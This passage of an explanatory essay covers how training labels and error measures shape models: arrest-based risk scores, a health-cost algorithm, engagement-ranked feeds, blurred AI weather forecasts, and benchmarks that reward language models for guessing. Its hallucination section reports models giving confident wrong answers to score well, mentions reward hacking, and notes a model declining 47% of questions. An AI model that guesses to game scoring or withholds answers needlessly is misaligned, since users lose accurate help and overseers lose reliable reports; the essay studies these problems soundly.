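A model that has only the arrest records must give both men the same forecast, and the best one is 2.25 arrests. If the builders add the neighbourhood, the model can correctly forecast 3 arrests for the first man and 1.5 for the second. The first man then appears twice as risky, although he will commit half as many offences. Adding the neighbourhood reduces the mean squared error for arrests from 0.56 to zero, but if a judge uses the forecasts as predictions of offences, it raises the error from 95.1 to 101.3.

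The forecasts go wrong because an arrest record depends on both the person's behaviour and the amount of policing. Among people with the same record, those who live under heavier policing have probably committed fewer offences.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a general condition for leaving a feature out of a model. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded label and Z the feature that might be added. Suppose that, among cases with the same values of the model's existing features, Z is correlated with Y′ but is either uncorrelated with Y or correlated with it in the opposite direction. The model will then predict Y better without Z. This version of the result assumes that the forecast changes by a fixed amount for each unit of Z, as in a linear regression.

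In that linear case, the change in mean squared error on the true outcome when the builders add Z works out as

$$\Delta = c\,\Big( E[\operatorname{Cov}(Y', Z \mid X)] - 2\,E[\operatorname{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X)] \Big)$$

A covariance is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The slope c has the same sign as the first covariance. If the second covariance is zero or has the opposite sign, Δ must be positive, so the error is larger. In the example neighbourhood, heavier policing goes with more future arrests but fewer future offences, so the two covariances have opposite signs.

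A feature can also do harm when its covariances with the label and the true outcome have the same sign. Under the formula, Δ is still positive if the covariance with the true outcome is less than half the covariance with the label. The sign condition therefore identifies only some harmful features.

Suppose instead that the mistakes in the label are random. A clerk recording how many illnesses each patient has sometimes types a number that is too high or too low, with no tendency either way and no connection to the patient. These errors don't change the label's covariance with Z, so the two covariances are equal, Δ is negative, and adding information still helps, as the standard advice says. The errors make the pattern harder to learn from a small sample, but they average out in a large one, whereas the effect of uneven policing does not.

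Some evidence suggests that policing distorts American arrest data in this way. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle, where concentrating police in certain places led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. Another study used mobile phone movement to measure speeding, and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for actual speeding.

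Researchers compared two risk models using 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county. Both models used each person's age and number of past arrests, and one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. No one knows how many offences these people later committed, so the researchers simulated them under a range of assumptions. The model without the district information had a better AUC when people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend again than others of the same age and record. Adding the district information improved the AUC only if those people were sufficiently more likely to offend.

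The second possibility is plausible, since police forces may send more officers to places with more crime. Whether to include the neighbourhood therefore depends on a relationship that we can't infer from arrest data, so a computer can't reliably choose the features from that data alone.

The health-care records allow a more direct test, because they contain both costs and illnesses. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a version released by Obermeyer's team, which contained synthetic values to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future costs, one with 150 predictors covering current health, past costs, age, sex and race, and the other with only the 128 that described current health.

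For each model, the researchers then counted how many of the selected patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model found more of these high-need patients at every programme size tested, and it selected more Black patients. Both models were still trained on the wrong label, cost, but the smaller one had no data on past spending or demographics, so it could predict costs only from the patients' health.

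This is good evidence that the problem can occur outside a constructed example. The benefit for the commercial algorithm may be smaller than this suggests, because that algorithm already left out race. The test removed 22 predictors together, so we can't tell which of them caused the harm.

### Clicks and what people value

Social media companies also have to choose a label. A company may want to show users posts that they value, but it can't observe value directly, though it can record every click and reply. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. Rankings like this follow *revealed preferences* (what people's behaviour suggests they want) rather than *stated preferences* (what people say they want).

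Engagement has more than one cause. Someone may reply to a post because she values it or because it has made her angry, so hostile language could predict more replies but less satisfaction. A feature is harmful when it predicts the measured outcome and the wanted outcome in opposite directions like this.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues examined which tweets Twitter's engagement ranking selected. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

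The table gives the average difference between the engagement and chronological rankings, in standard deviations. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Difference under engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
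| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Users liked the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking very slightly better overall than the most recent tweets, so engagement was of some use as a label. For political tweets, however, they preferred the most recent ones, unranked. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so it was working well by the company's measure.

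People's behaviour may be a better guide to what they want than their survey answers. Economists have often trusted what people do over what they say, because people may give answers that make them look good and then act differently. For example, someone who tells a researcher that she dislikes political arguments may still read them every evening. The survey doesn't show whether she enjoys or regrets this, but it does show that clicks and survey answers measure different things.

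Milli and colleagues also tested a ranking based on the survey answers. For each user, they selected the ten tweets that the user most wanted to see from the roughly twenty in the study. These tweets were happier and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement ranking.

Almost all of the new ranking's reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The ranking reduced attacks on the reader's own side, but attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the new ranking and the engagement ranking. A feed ranked by stated preferences could be more pleasant but have the side effect of showing people fewer opposing views.

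The researchers avoided this in a variant that put the less hostile tweets first when a user rated several equally. It greatly reduced hostility without showing more tweets from the user's own side. These results are exploratory. The pool of tweets was very small, whereas a platform could choose from thousands of posts and might find polite opponents whom users would be happy to read. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

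*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the choice between kinds of engagement matters a good deal. The researchers asked 715 American users of X about their personal values, such as caring for others or respect for tradition. They used a language model to identify the values in posts from accounts the users followed, then checked which posts the algorithm was more likely to show.

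People tended to follow accounts that shared their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between users' values and the values the algorithm promoted was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A replication found a slightly positive correlation for Republicans. These correlations are modest, but an algorithm that served users' values should have produced a positive one.

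The posts people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well. Among Democrats, the correlation was 0.41 for reposts and 0.25 for likes, but −0.07 for replies. According to the researchers, X gives the predicted probability of a reply up to 27 times the weight of the predicted probability of a like.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that users reply to posts they disagree with and the algorithm then shows them more such posts, which could make the mismatch grow over time. Their data are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because the study observed users without changing their feeds. The analysis of personal engagement is based on 961 actions by 149 people.

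Northwestern University (2026) reports a two-month experiment that compared three ways of ranking a social media feed, with about 20 million posts. One feed imitated the engagement rankings of the large platforms, and another showed the newest posts first. The third ranked toxic posts and posts from people who post extremely often lower, and constructive discussion higher. Participants answered weekly surveys. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without reducing people's enjoyment of the platform.

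This is encouraging, although the researchers chose what to promote rather than basing it on each user's wishes. Milli and colleagues mention a similar result from an experiment on Twitter, where ranking politically hostile posts lower did not reduce users' likes and shares. It is less clear that changing a feed changes political attitudes. In experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months, changes to the ranking had no significant effect on how people felt about the other political side.

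Companies may also have a different goal from their users. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains that most platforms earn the great majority of their revenue from advertising, so they need people to stay and see advertisements. Time on the platform is a fairly good label if the goal is revenue, but it is biased when the company treats it as a measure of what users value.

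### Fixing the label

The most direct remedy is to train on an outcome closer to the one wanted. Obermeyer's team contacted the manufacturer of the health-care algorithm, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then trained the algorithm to predict an index combining health and cost instead of future cost, keeping the same features and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

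This fairly small change produced a large improvement without a new algorithm. The change was possible because hospitals already had the health records, but developers of crime prediction systems have no comparable records of undetected offences.

The new label is also imperfect, because it counts only the chronic conditions that a doctor has diagnosed and can miss illnesses in people who rarely see one. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness for the same reasons that they have lower bills, the count still underestimates their needs. The researchers also used recorded conditions to measure the gap that shrank by 84%, so that figure can't include this remaining error.

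If the true outcome is too expensive to record for everyone, builders can record it for a few cases. An email provider could, with its customers' permission, pay people to read 1,000 random messages from the spam folder. If 30 were legitimate, the share of legitimate messages in the whole folder would probably be between 2% and 4%. Such a sample may be too small to train a filter, but large enough to reveal a serious problem. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend using samples like this to check which features help predict the true outcome.

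Small samples can also help with choosing a label. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, took a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the health-care data, with equal numbers of Black and white patients. Their method estimates how many records a small neural network would need to learn the patterns in each group. If the estimates for high-risk Black and white patients differ a lot, the label is probably selecting different kinds of patient from each group.

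With total costs as the label, the difference was 0.47 on a logarithmic scale, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many records as the other. With chronic conditions as the label, chance could explain the difference. The method would therefore have favoured the better label before anyone built the full system. However, it checks only whether the selected groups resemble each other, so a label that was equally misleading for everyone would pass.

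Builders can also combine several labels, as the health-care manufacturer did. Social media companies already combine different types of engagement, and many add predictions of how users would answer surveys. According to Milli and colleagues, experts from seven large platforms agreed that these predictions can make users more likely to return. But companies have far fewer survey answers than clicks, so the answers are harder to predict and engagement still dominates the ranking.

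Researchers are looking for better ways to collect stated preferences. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment that re-ranked tweets using each user's answers to a values questionnaire and showed the result beside the engagement feed. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports a study in which young Americans designed feeds for imaginary people with particular values. The study concludes that ranking by stated preferences is a promising complement to engagement ranking, though designing a feed for an imaginary person is quite different from using one every day.

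Combining labels helps only if their errors differ. For example, adding hospital bills to insurance payments would not correct for patients who never reached the hospital. Someone also has to choose the weights, and the heavy weight on replies at X suggests that a poor choice can outweigh the benefit of including better signals.

Leaving out features is the easiest remedy and probably the one to try when no better label exists. But it requires judging how each feature relates to an outcome that nobody has recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest simulating the true outcome under many plausible assumptions, as they did with offences, to see whether the decision changes. They advise particular caution with features that have no obvious direct connection to the risk, such as past medical spending, which doesn't itself cause illness.

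### Comparing a biased model with people

A hospital might accept all this and still argue that an imperfect model is better than people deciding without one. Obermeyer himself told Scientific American that humans are biased too. The argument should be taken seriously because the evidence for statistical prediction is strong, and rejecting every imperfect label would mean rejecting nearly every model.

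The health-care study offers some evidence that a model trained on the wrong label can still identify sicker patients than the existing process does. Patients enrolled in the hospital's actual programme, where doctors made many of the decisions, had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions. If the hospital had instead enrolled the same number of people with the highest predicted costs, those patients would have had 4.7%. But slightly fewer of them would have been Black, 17.2% compared with 19.2%.

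The comparison is not quite fair to the doctors. They were already working with the algorithm's scores, and eligibility rules limited whom they could enrol. They may also have known which patients would accept help. But they corrected little of the racial gap. The group they enrolled was 19.2% Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced a group that was 18.3% Black, and chance could explain the difference.

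A third option in the same simulation, enrolling the patients with the worst *predicted health*, would have covered 7.6% of all active chronic conditions, and 29.2% of those patients would have been Black. So the cost model may have been better than the hospital's existing process, but that was a poor reason to keep it when the hospital's own records could support a much better model.

This comparison is harder to make for crime, because arrests are used to test the model as well as to train it. Suppose a judge knows that police make far more arrests in one neighbourhood, so she gives less weight to a defendant's record there. She may be right about who will commit another offence, but if researchers score her decisions against later arrests, she will still appear to forecast worse than a model that has learned where the police patrol.

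## What the error measure itself rewards

Side effects can arise even when every label is correct. A rain gauge shows how much rain fell and a biopsy shows whether a patient has cancer, but a model's builders still have to decide how much each kind of mistake counts. That choice determines which forecasts score best, and sometimes the best-scoring forecast is one nobody wants.

### The average of two futures

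Suppose a storm will either hit a town tomorrow and bring 20 mm of rain or miss it and bring none, with equal chance. A model has to give a single number f, and its builders train it to minimise the squared difference between the forecast and the rainfall. The expected error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} f^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(20 - f)^2 = 100 + (f - 10)^2$$

If there is an equal chance of no rain and 20 mm of rain, forecasting 10 mm minimises the expected squared error, at 100, while forecasting either 0 or 20 mm gives 200. But 10 mm won't fall in either case, and a farmer deciding whether to irrigate would rather know the two possible outcomes.

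Different error measures favour different forecasts from the same data. If a storm has a 40% chance of bringing 20 mm of rain, and no rain falls otherwise, squared error is lowest on average for a forecast of 8 mm, the mean. Absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, is lowest on average for a forecast of 0 mm, the median. Neither measure is wrong in general, but a reservoir manager who cares about total rainfall over a year needs the mean, because its errors roughly cancel out.

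On a map, squared error can favour a forecast that misses a storm entirely over one that puts it in slightly the wrong place. Suppose a storm raises the wind speed by 30 metres per second in one square of a grid and leaves the other squares calm. A forecast that puts the storm one square too far east is wrong in two squares, for a total squared error of 30² + 30² = 1,800. A forecast with no storm is wrong in only one square and has a total squared error of 900. Meteorologists call this the double penalty.

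If a storm adds 30 metres per second to the wind in one of ten squares, and each square is equally likely, forecasting an extra 3 metres per second in all ten gives the lowest expected squared error. The total is 27² + 9 × 3² = 810, compared with an expected 1,620 for forecasting the full storm in a single square. The best-scoring map therefore shows slightly stronger wind across all ten squares and no storm.

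Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive the general rule. Let the real weather vary with a standard deviation of 1, the forecast with a standard deviation of σ, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma\rho$$

For a weather forecast with the correct mean, the mean squared error is lowest when the ratio of the forecast's standard deviation to that of the observations (σ) equals the correlation between the two (ρ). If the correlation is 0.6, a forecast with realistic variability has an error of 0.80 times the observed variance. Shrinking the forecast's departures from the mean by 40% reduces this to 0.64, although the flatter forecast contains no more information about the weather.

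### Blurred storms in AI weather models

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, whereas conventional ones solve the equations of atmospheric physics. In 2023 several AI models matched or beat the main physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) in forecasts up to ten days ahead. Their developers typically trained them to minimise squared error, and the forecasts came out too smooth.

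Subich and colleagues measured the blur in GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model with grid squares a quarter of a degree wide. Its five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the natural variance in patterns about 1,250 km across, and a larger share in smaller ones. Its five-day forecast for Hurricane Ian in 2022 put the storm within about 125 km of its actual position but made it unrealistically weak. A hurricane's path depends on winds over thousands of kilometres, which are fairly predictable, but training on squared error averages away the finer detail that its strength depends on.

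To fix this, the researchers split the squared error into two parts:

$$(\sigma - 1)^2 + 2\sigma(1 - \rho)$$

The first part measures whether the forecast has the right amount of variation, and the second measures whether the highs and lows are in the right places. The second part is multiplied by σ, so flattening the forecast makes it smaller. Subich and colleagues replaced that σ with the variance of the forecast or of the real weather, whichever is larger. With a correlation of 0.6, the flattened forecast now has an error of 0.96 and the realistic one still has 0.80, so flattening no longer helps. They applied the formula separately to patterns of each size.

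Retraining GraphCast with this loss took about 26 days on one graphics processor, compared with roughly a year to train similar models from scratch. The new version largely corrected the old one's tendency to forecast tropical cyclones as too weak, and it forecast their positions as accurately as before. Its "effective resolution" improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the two figures reflect different faults. The old model has too little variation in patterns smaller than 1,250 km, while the new one has too much in patterns smaller than 160 km.

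Another remedy is to produce an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that each show one possible future. For the uncertain storm, half the members would show 0 mm and half 20 mm. ECMWF trained one such model, AIFS-CRPS, on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). This score is the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between the members. The split ensemble scores 10 − 5 = 5, which is better than the 10 scored by an ensemble whose members all show 10 mm. Like the Brier score, the CRPS is a proper scoring rule, so honest probabilities give the best expected score.

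Researchers disagree about whether AI models can predict weather more extreme than any in their training data. According to *Beyond the record* (2026), Zhang and colleagues tested GraphCast and two other single-forecast models on record heat, cold and wind, and concluded that AI weather models are structurally limited in such conditions. *Beyond the record* disputes that this is true of AI weather models in general, citing newer, probabilistic models.

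*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports a test of forecasts for record-breaking heat. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For Google's WeatherNext 2, an AI ensemble, the share was 9% to 17%.

The study also warns against judging a model trained on squared error by record-breaking days alone. If we counted only the days when the storm hit the town, a forecaster who always said 20 mm would look perfect, and the 10 mm forecast would look poor despite having the lowest squared error over all days. Zhang and colleagues' result may therefore reflect the training objective more than AI itself.

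A standard statistical correction of the physics-based ensemble missed only 9% to 16% of the heat records, about the same as WeatherNext 2, so the heat results don't show that AI was essential either. Heat is also a fairly easy test of blurring. Subich and colleagues found that even the original GraphCast produced realistic temperature extremes, while its wind extremes improved with the new loss.

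### Rare illnesses

Classifiers have a similar problem when one category is rare, because accuracy can favour a program that never detects it. Suppose 20 people out of 1,000 have an illness. A program that calls everyone healthy is right about 980 people, so its accuracy is 98%. A test that finds 16 of the ill people and raises 44 false alarms makes 48 mistakes, so its accuracy is lower, at 95.2%.

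Accuracy counts a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad. *Cost-sensitive scoring* gives them different weights. If a missed illness is c times as bad as a false alarm, the program that calls everyone healthy has a penalty of 20c, and the test has a penalty of 4c + 44. The test is better when c is greater than 2.75. If c is 10, the penalties are 200 and 84.

For some illnesses c may be below 2.75, for example if no treatment exists and the follow-up examination is dangerous. Only 16 of the 60 people with a positive result are ill, so most of the examinations would be on healthy people. Doctors and patients have to judge whether the examinations are worthwhile, and the accuracy figure contains no information about that.

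A simple protection is to report results for the ill and the healthy separately, as the Swedish mammography trial did. The test detects 80% of the ill and clears 95.5% of the healthy, while the program that calls everyone healthy detects none of the ill and clears all of the healthy. The program's failure also shows in its AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

If missing an ill person is ten times as bad as following up a healthy one, builders can give each ill person ten times the weight of a healthy one in training. But this distorts the probabilities. Someone with a 27% chance of being ill would get a forecast of about 79%, which could frighten a patient who took it literally. It is often better to train on the ordinary log loss and account for the difference when setting the threshold, as with the spam filter. The clinic should then follow up anyone with more than a 1 in 11 chance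 of being ill.

### Small groups

Penalising some kinds of mistake more than others doesn't help if the mistakes are all equally bad but fall mostly on one group. Suppose a clinic serves 900 people from one group and 100 from another, and can choose between two models.

| | Large group (900) | Small group (100) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% right | 60% right | 91.5% right |
| Model B | 92% right | 85% right | 91.3% right |

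Model A has the lower average error because it makes 27 fewer mistakes in the large group and 25 more in the small one, for a net reduction of two. But choosing model A raises the chance of a mistake from 15% to 40% for a member of the small group, while lowering it by only three percentage points for a member of the large group.

The result also depends on the small group's share of the test set. Model A has the better average only if that group makes up less than about 10.7% of the cases. With 110 people from the group in every 1,000, model B would have the better one. If the group is under-represented in the data, as Welsh messages were in the spam filter's archive, the average will favour model A even more strongly.

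A difference of two people in 1,000 could easily be chance, but a difference of 25 in 100 is very unlikely to be. A builder who picks the model with the best average would be choosing based on noise and overlooking the one clear difference between the models. Reporting accuracy for each group would reveal that difference. Builders can also train for the worst-served group or impose a fairness condition, though someone must first decide which groups to count.

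### Why a language model might guess

Developers often test language models with exams that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that guesses when it is unsure will score higher on average than one that says "I don't know".

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this marking helps to explain *hallucinations*, plausible falsehoods that a model states confidently. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

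"Why Language Models Hallucinate" begins with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text by minimising the log loss. The paper shows that the model will produce some falsehoods even if the training text contains none. The proof compares writing true statements with the task of classifying statements as true or false, when half are true and half are randomly chosen false ones.

Any language model can do this sorting. If there are E possible false statements, we count a statement as true when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of the mixture, so mistaking it for a true one adds that much to the classification error. But the model also writes that statement with a probability of more than 1/E, so it adds at least twice as much to the writing error. After allowing for mistakes in the other direction, the result is

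$$\text{writing error} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{classification error} - \frac{V}{E} - \delta$$

V is the number of valid statements, so V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday, for instance, has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in real text. Training on the log loss tends to make δ small, because the model could otherwise reduce its loss by rescaling its probabilities.

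The model will therefore write falsehoods wherever it can't tell true statements from false ones. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this bound, which didn't cover questions or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

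A program could avoid hallucinating by looking up answers in a database and responding "I don't know" to everything else. But it would be terrible at predicting ordinary text, so training on the log loss would never produce it. Hallucinations are a side effect of an objective that rewards resembling real text.

Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such falsehoods, and use benchmarks to choose the best version. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading rubric an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a fair answer containing falsehoods.

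The effect on rankings can be large. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Nature* version) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test with 4,326 factual questions. The last column of the table gives the score per 100 questions after deducting one point for each wrong answer.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with deductions |
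|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini scored lower in the ordinary test because it declined to guess.

### Making wrong answers cost something

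The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is cost-sensitive scoring. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its average score is

$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t}$$

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, at 75% it loses 3, and at 90% it loses 9. The email provider's threshold follows the same rule.

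Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in school exams. Kalai and colleagues' main addition is to state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric, and to do this in the benchmarks that developers already care about. At least one newer benchmark, AA-Omniscience, penalises errors by default. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built it at the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions and a scale from −100 to 100. A model scores 0 if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

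The 2026 paper tested open rubrics on four leading models of the time, using a simple safeguard against hallucination: each model answered a question twice and said "I don't know" if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer optimising for accuracy would reject it. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. When the prompt stated the rubric, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero, the models were told to guess, and the safeguard picked the better answer.

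This supports the claim that marking affects which safeguards look worthwhile. However, even with stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models without the safeguard answered too often. They scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

### Does the model know when it is guessing?

Several critics argue that better incentives can't help a model that can't reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) says the argument for better incentives assumes that a model has some access to its own uncertainty. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) adds that the necessary information is often missing even from a model's internal states, and cites factual errors that models make with high confidence. A penalty for wrong answers doesn't encourage a model to withhold an answer it rates as 95% likely to be right.

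Kalai and colleagues count missing knowledge as a cause, but *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that their analysis doesn't separate the effect of missing knowledge from the effect of incentives.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, comes closer to separating the effect of the prompt's wording from that of the penalty. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models on 1,000 short questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share by only 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the wording and hardly at all to the penalty.

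In another test, Moon gave each model a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct. If the probability is 80%, for example, the model should give the answer when the threshold is 50% and withhold it when the threshold is 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. Lack of self-knowledge can't explain this failure, because the prompt supplied the probability.

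Larger models may do better, and the four leading models in the *Nature* study mostly abstained more as the threshold rose. But *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models of various sizes and found that they kept answering almost every question even when the penalty made widespread abstention the best policy. Models can also abstain too often. Moon cites a study in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a stated threshold of only 10%.

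Most of these experiments changed the instructions to a finished model, so they don't test Kalai and colleagues' larger claim that developers would build different models if benchmarks penalised errors. Training experiments give mixed results. Moon trained one small model on examples with different thresholds, and it didn't consistently follow thresholds it hadn't seen. According to Moon, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) found that a single model trained to adjust to a stated penalty responded only weakly. Separate models, each trained for one fixed penalty, did better, and at high penalties they beat a threshold applied from outside the model. Training incentives can apparently change when a model answers, even if the model learns little about adapting to new thresholds or penalties.

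A separate program can apply the threshold instead of the model. It takes the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, adjusts that estimate using questions with known answers, and withholds the answer if the result is below the threshold. This guarantees that raising the threshold never leads to more answers, but the method still needs good estimates. When Moon fitted the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse at a 75% threshold than offering "I abstain" as an answer.

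Someone also has to choose the threshold. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift, and that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. A benchmark with a single penalty would count both errors equally.

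## Shortcuts, leakage and specification gaming

A high test score shows that a model gave the right answers, but not how it reached them. Suppose the email provider builds its archive from spam collected in January and legitimate mail collected in June. Even if the labels are correct and the error measure is reasonable, a filter could separate the two by date alone, without learning anything about spam. It would have almost no loss on the archive, or on a test set held back from it, but in July it would probably let all the spam through.

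### Right answers from the wrong evidence

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word "shortcut" for a rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. In its simplest example, a neural network was trained to sort pictures of stars and moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned these positions instead of the shapes. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the researchers changed the layout.

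A shortcut is harder to notice than overfitting. A held-out test set doesn't reveal it, because the test set comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend testing on data that differ systematically from the training data.

Shortcuts survive partly because a training example changes a model's weights less when the prediction is closer to the label. An untrained model might give a photo of a cow a 50% chance of showing a cow, an error of 0.5. Once the model has a large weight on grass, it might give a cow in a meadow 99%, an error of 0.01. That photo now changes every other weight, including any for horns or legs, by a fiftieth as much as before. A cow on a beach would still cause a large adjustment, but the training set may contain very few such photos. Collecting more photos doesn't necessarily help, since most of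 the new cows will be standing on grass too.

In a well-known medical example, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's. Another network, trained to identify where an X-ray came from, was right more than 99.9% of the time for both institutions.

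A program can score well by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from, while ignoring the lungs. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined data came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH. A program that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one will therefore correctly rank a random pneumonia case above a random X-ray without pneumonia in 0.91 × 0.80, or about 73%, of pairs. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same place, and ranking them at random gets half of these right. The AUC should therefore be about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test set.

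The network trained on X-rays from both institutions had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places. When the researchers tested it on each institution separately, so that recognising the hospital could not help, the AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. On X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana, it was 0.815, but this figure is imprecise because the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

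A controlled experiment gives better evidence that the difference between hospitals was responsible. The researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each institution. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one as at the other, the network scored better on new X-rays from those two institutions than a network trained with equal rates, but it had no such advantage on X-rays from Indiana.

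The 0.931 greatly overstates how well the model identifies which of a Mount Sinai doctor's own patients are ill. X-rays from Mount Sinai really were more likely to show pneumonia, so the hospital could count as legitimate evidence, but it doesn't help her distinguish between patients who are all at the same hospital.

Newer medical models have the same problem. Pathology foundation models are large networks trained on microscope images of tissue. Other developers adapt them for tasks such as classifying cancers. Laboratories stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, so images differ between medical centres. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that, across ten such models, the medical centre could be predicted from the models' internal representations of an image more accurately than the type of tissue or cancer. When classifiers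 built on these models got a cancer wrong, they tended to confuse it with other cancers from the same centre. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the centre could be predicted with 93% to 99% accuracy from all but one of the ten models.

Developers can reduce this problem if they know which difference to remove. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes further training that targets differences in stains and scanners. This training made every model tested more robust to a change of medical centre, and the models were almost as good as before at telling types of tissue apart.

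### Medical questions without the picture

Many newer AI systems are multimodal, meaning they accept images as well as text. Developers often test them on multiple-choice questions about medical images. A simple way to check for shortcuts is to remove the image and see whether the system still answers correctly.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 66% right with the images and 38% without them, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

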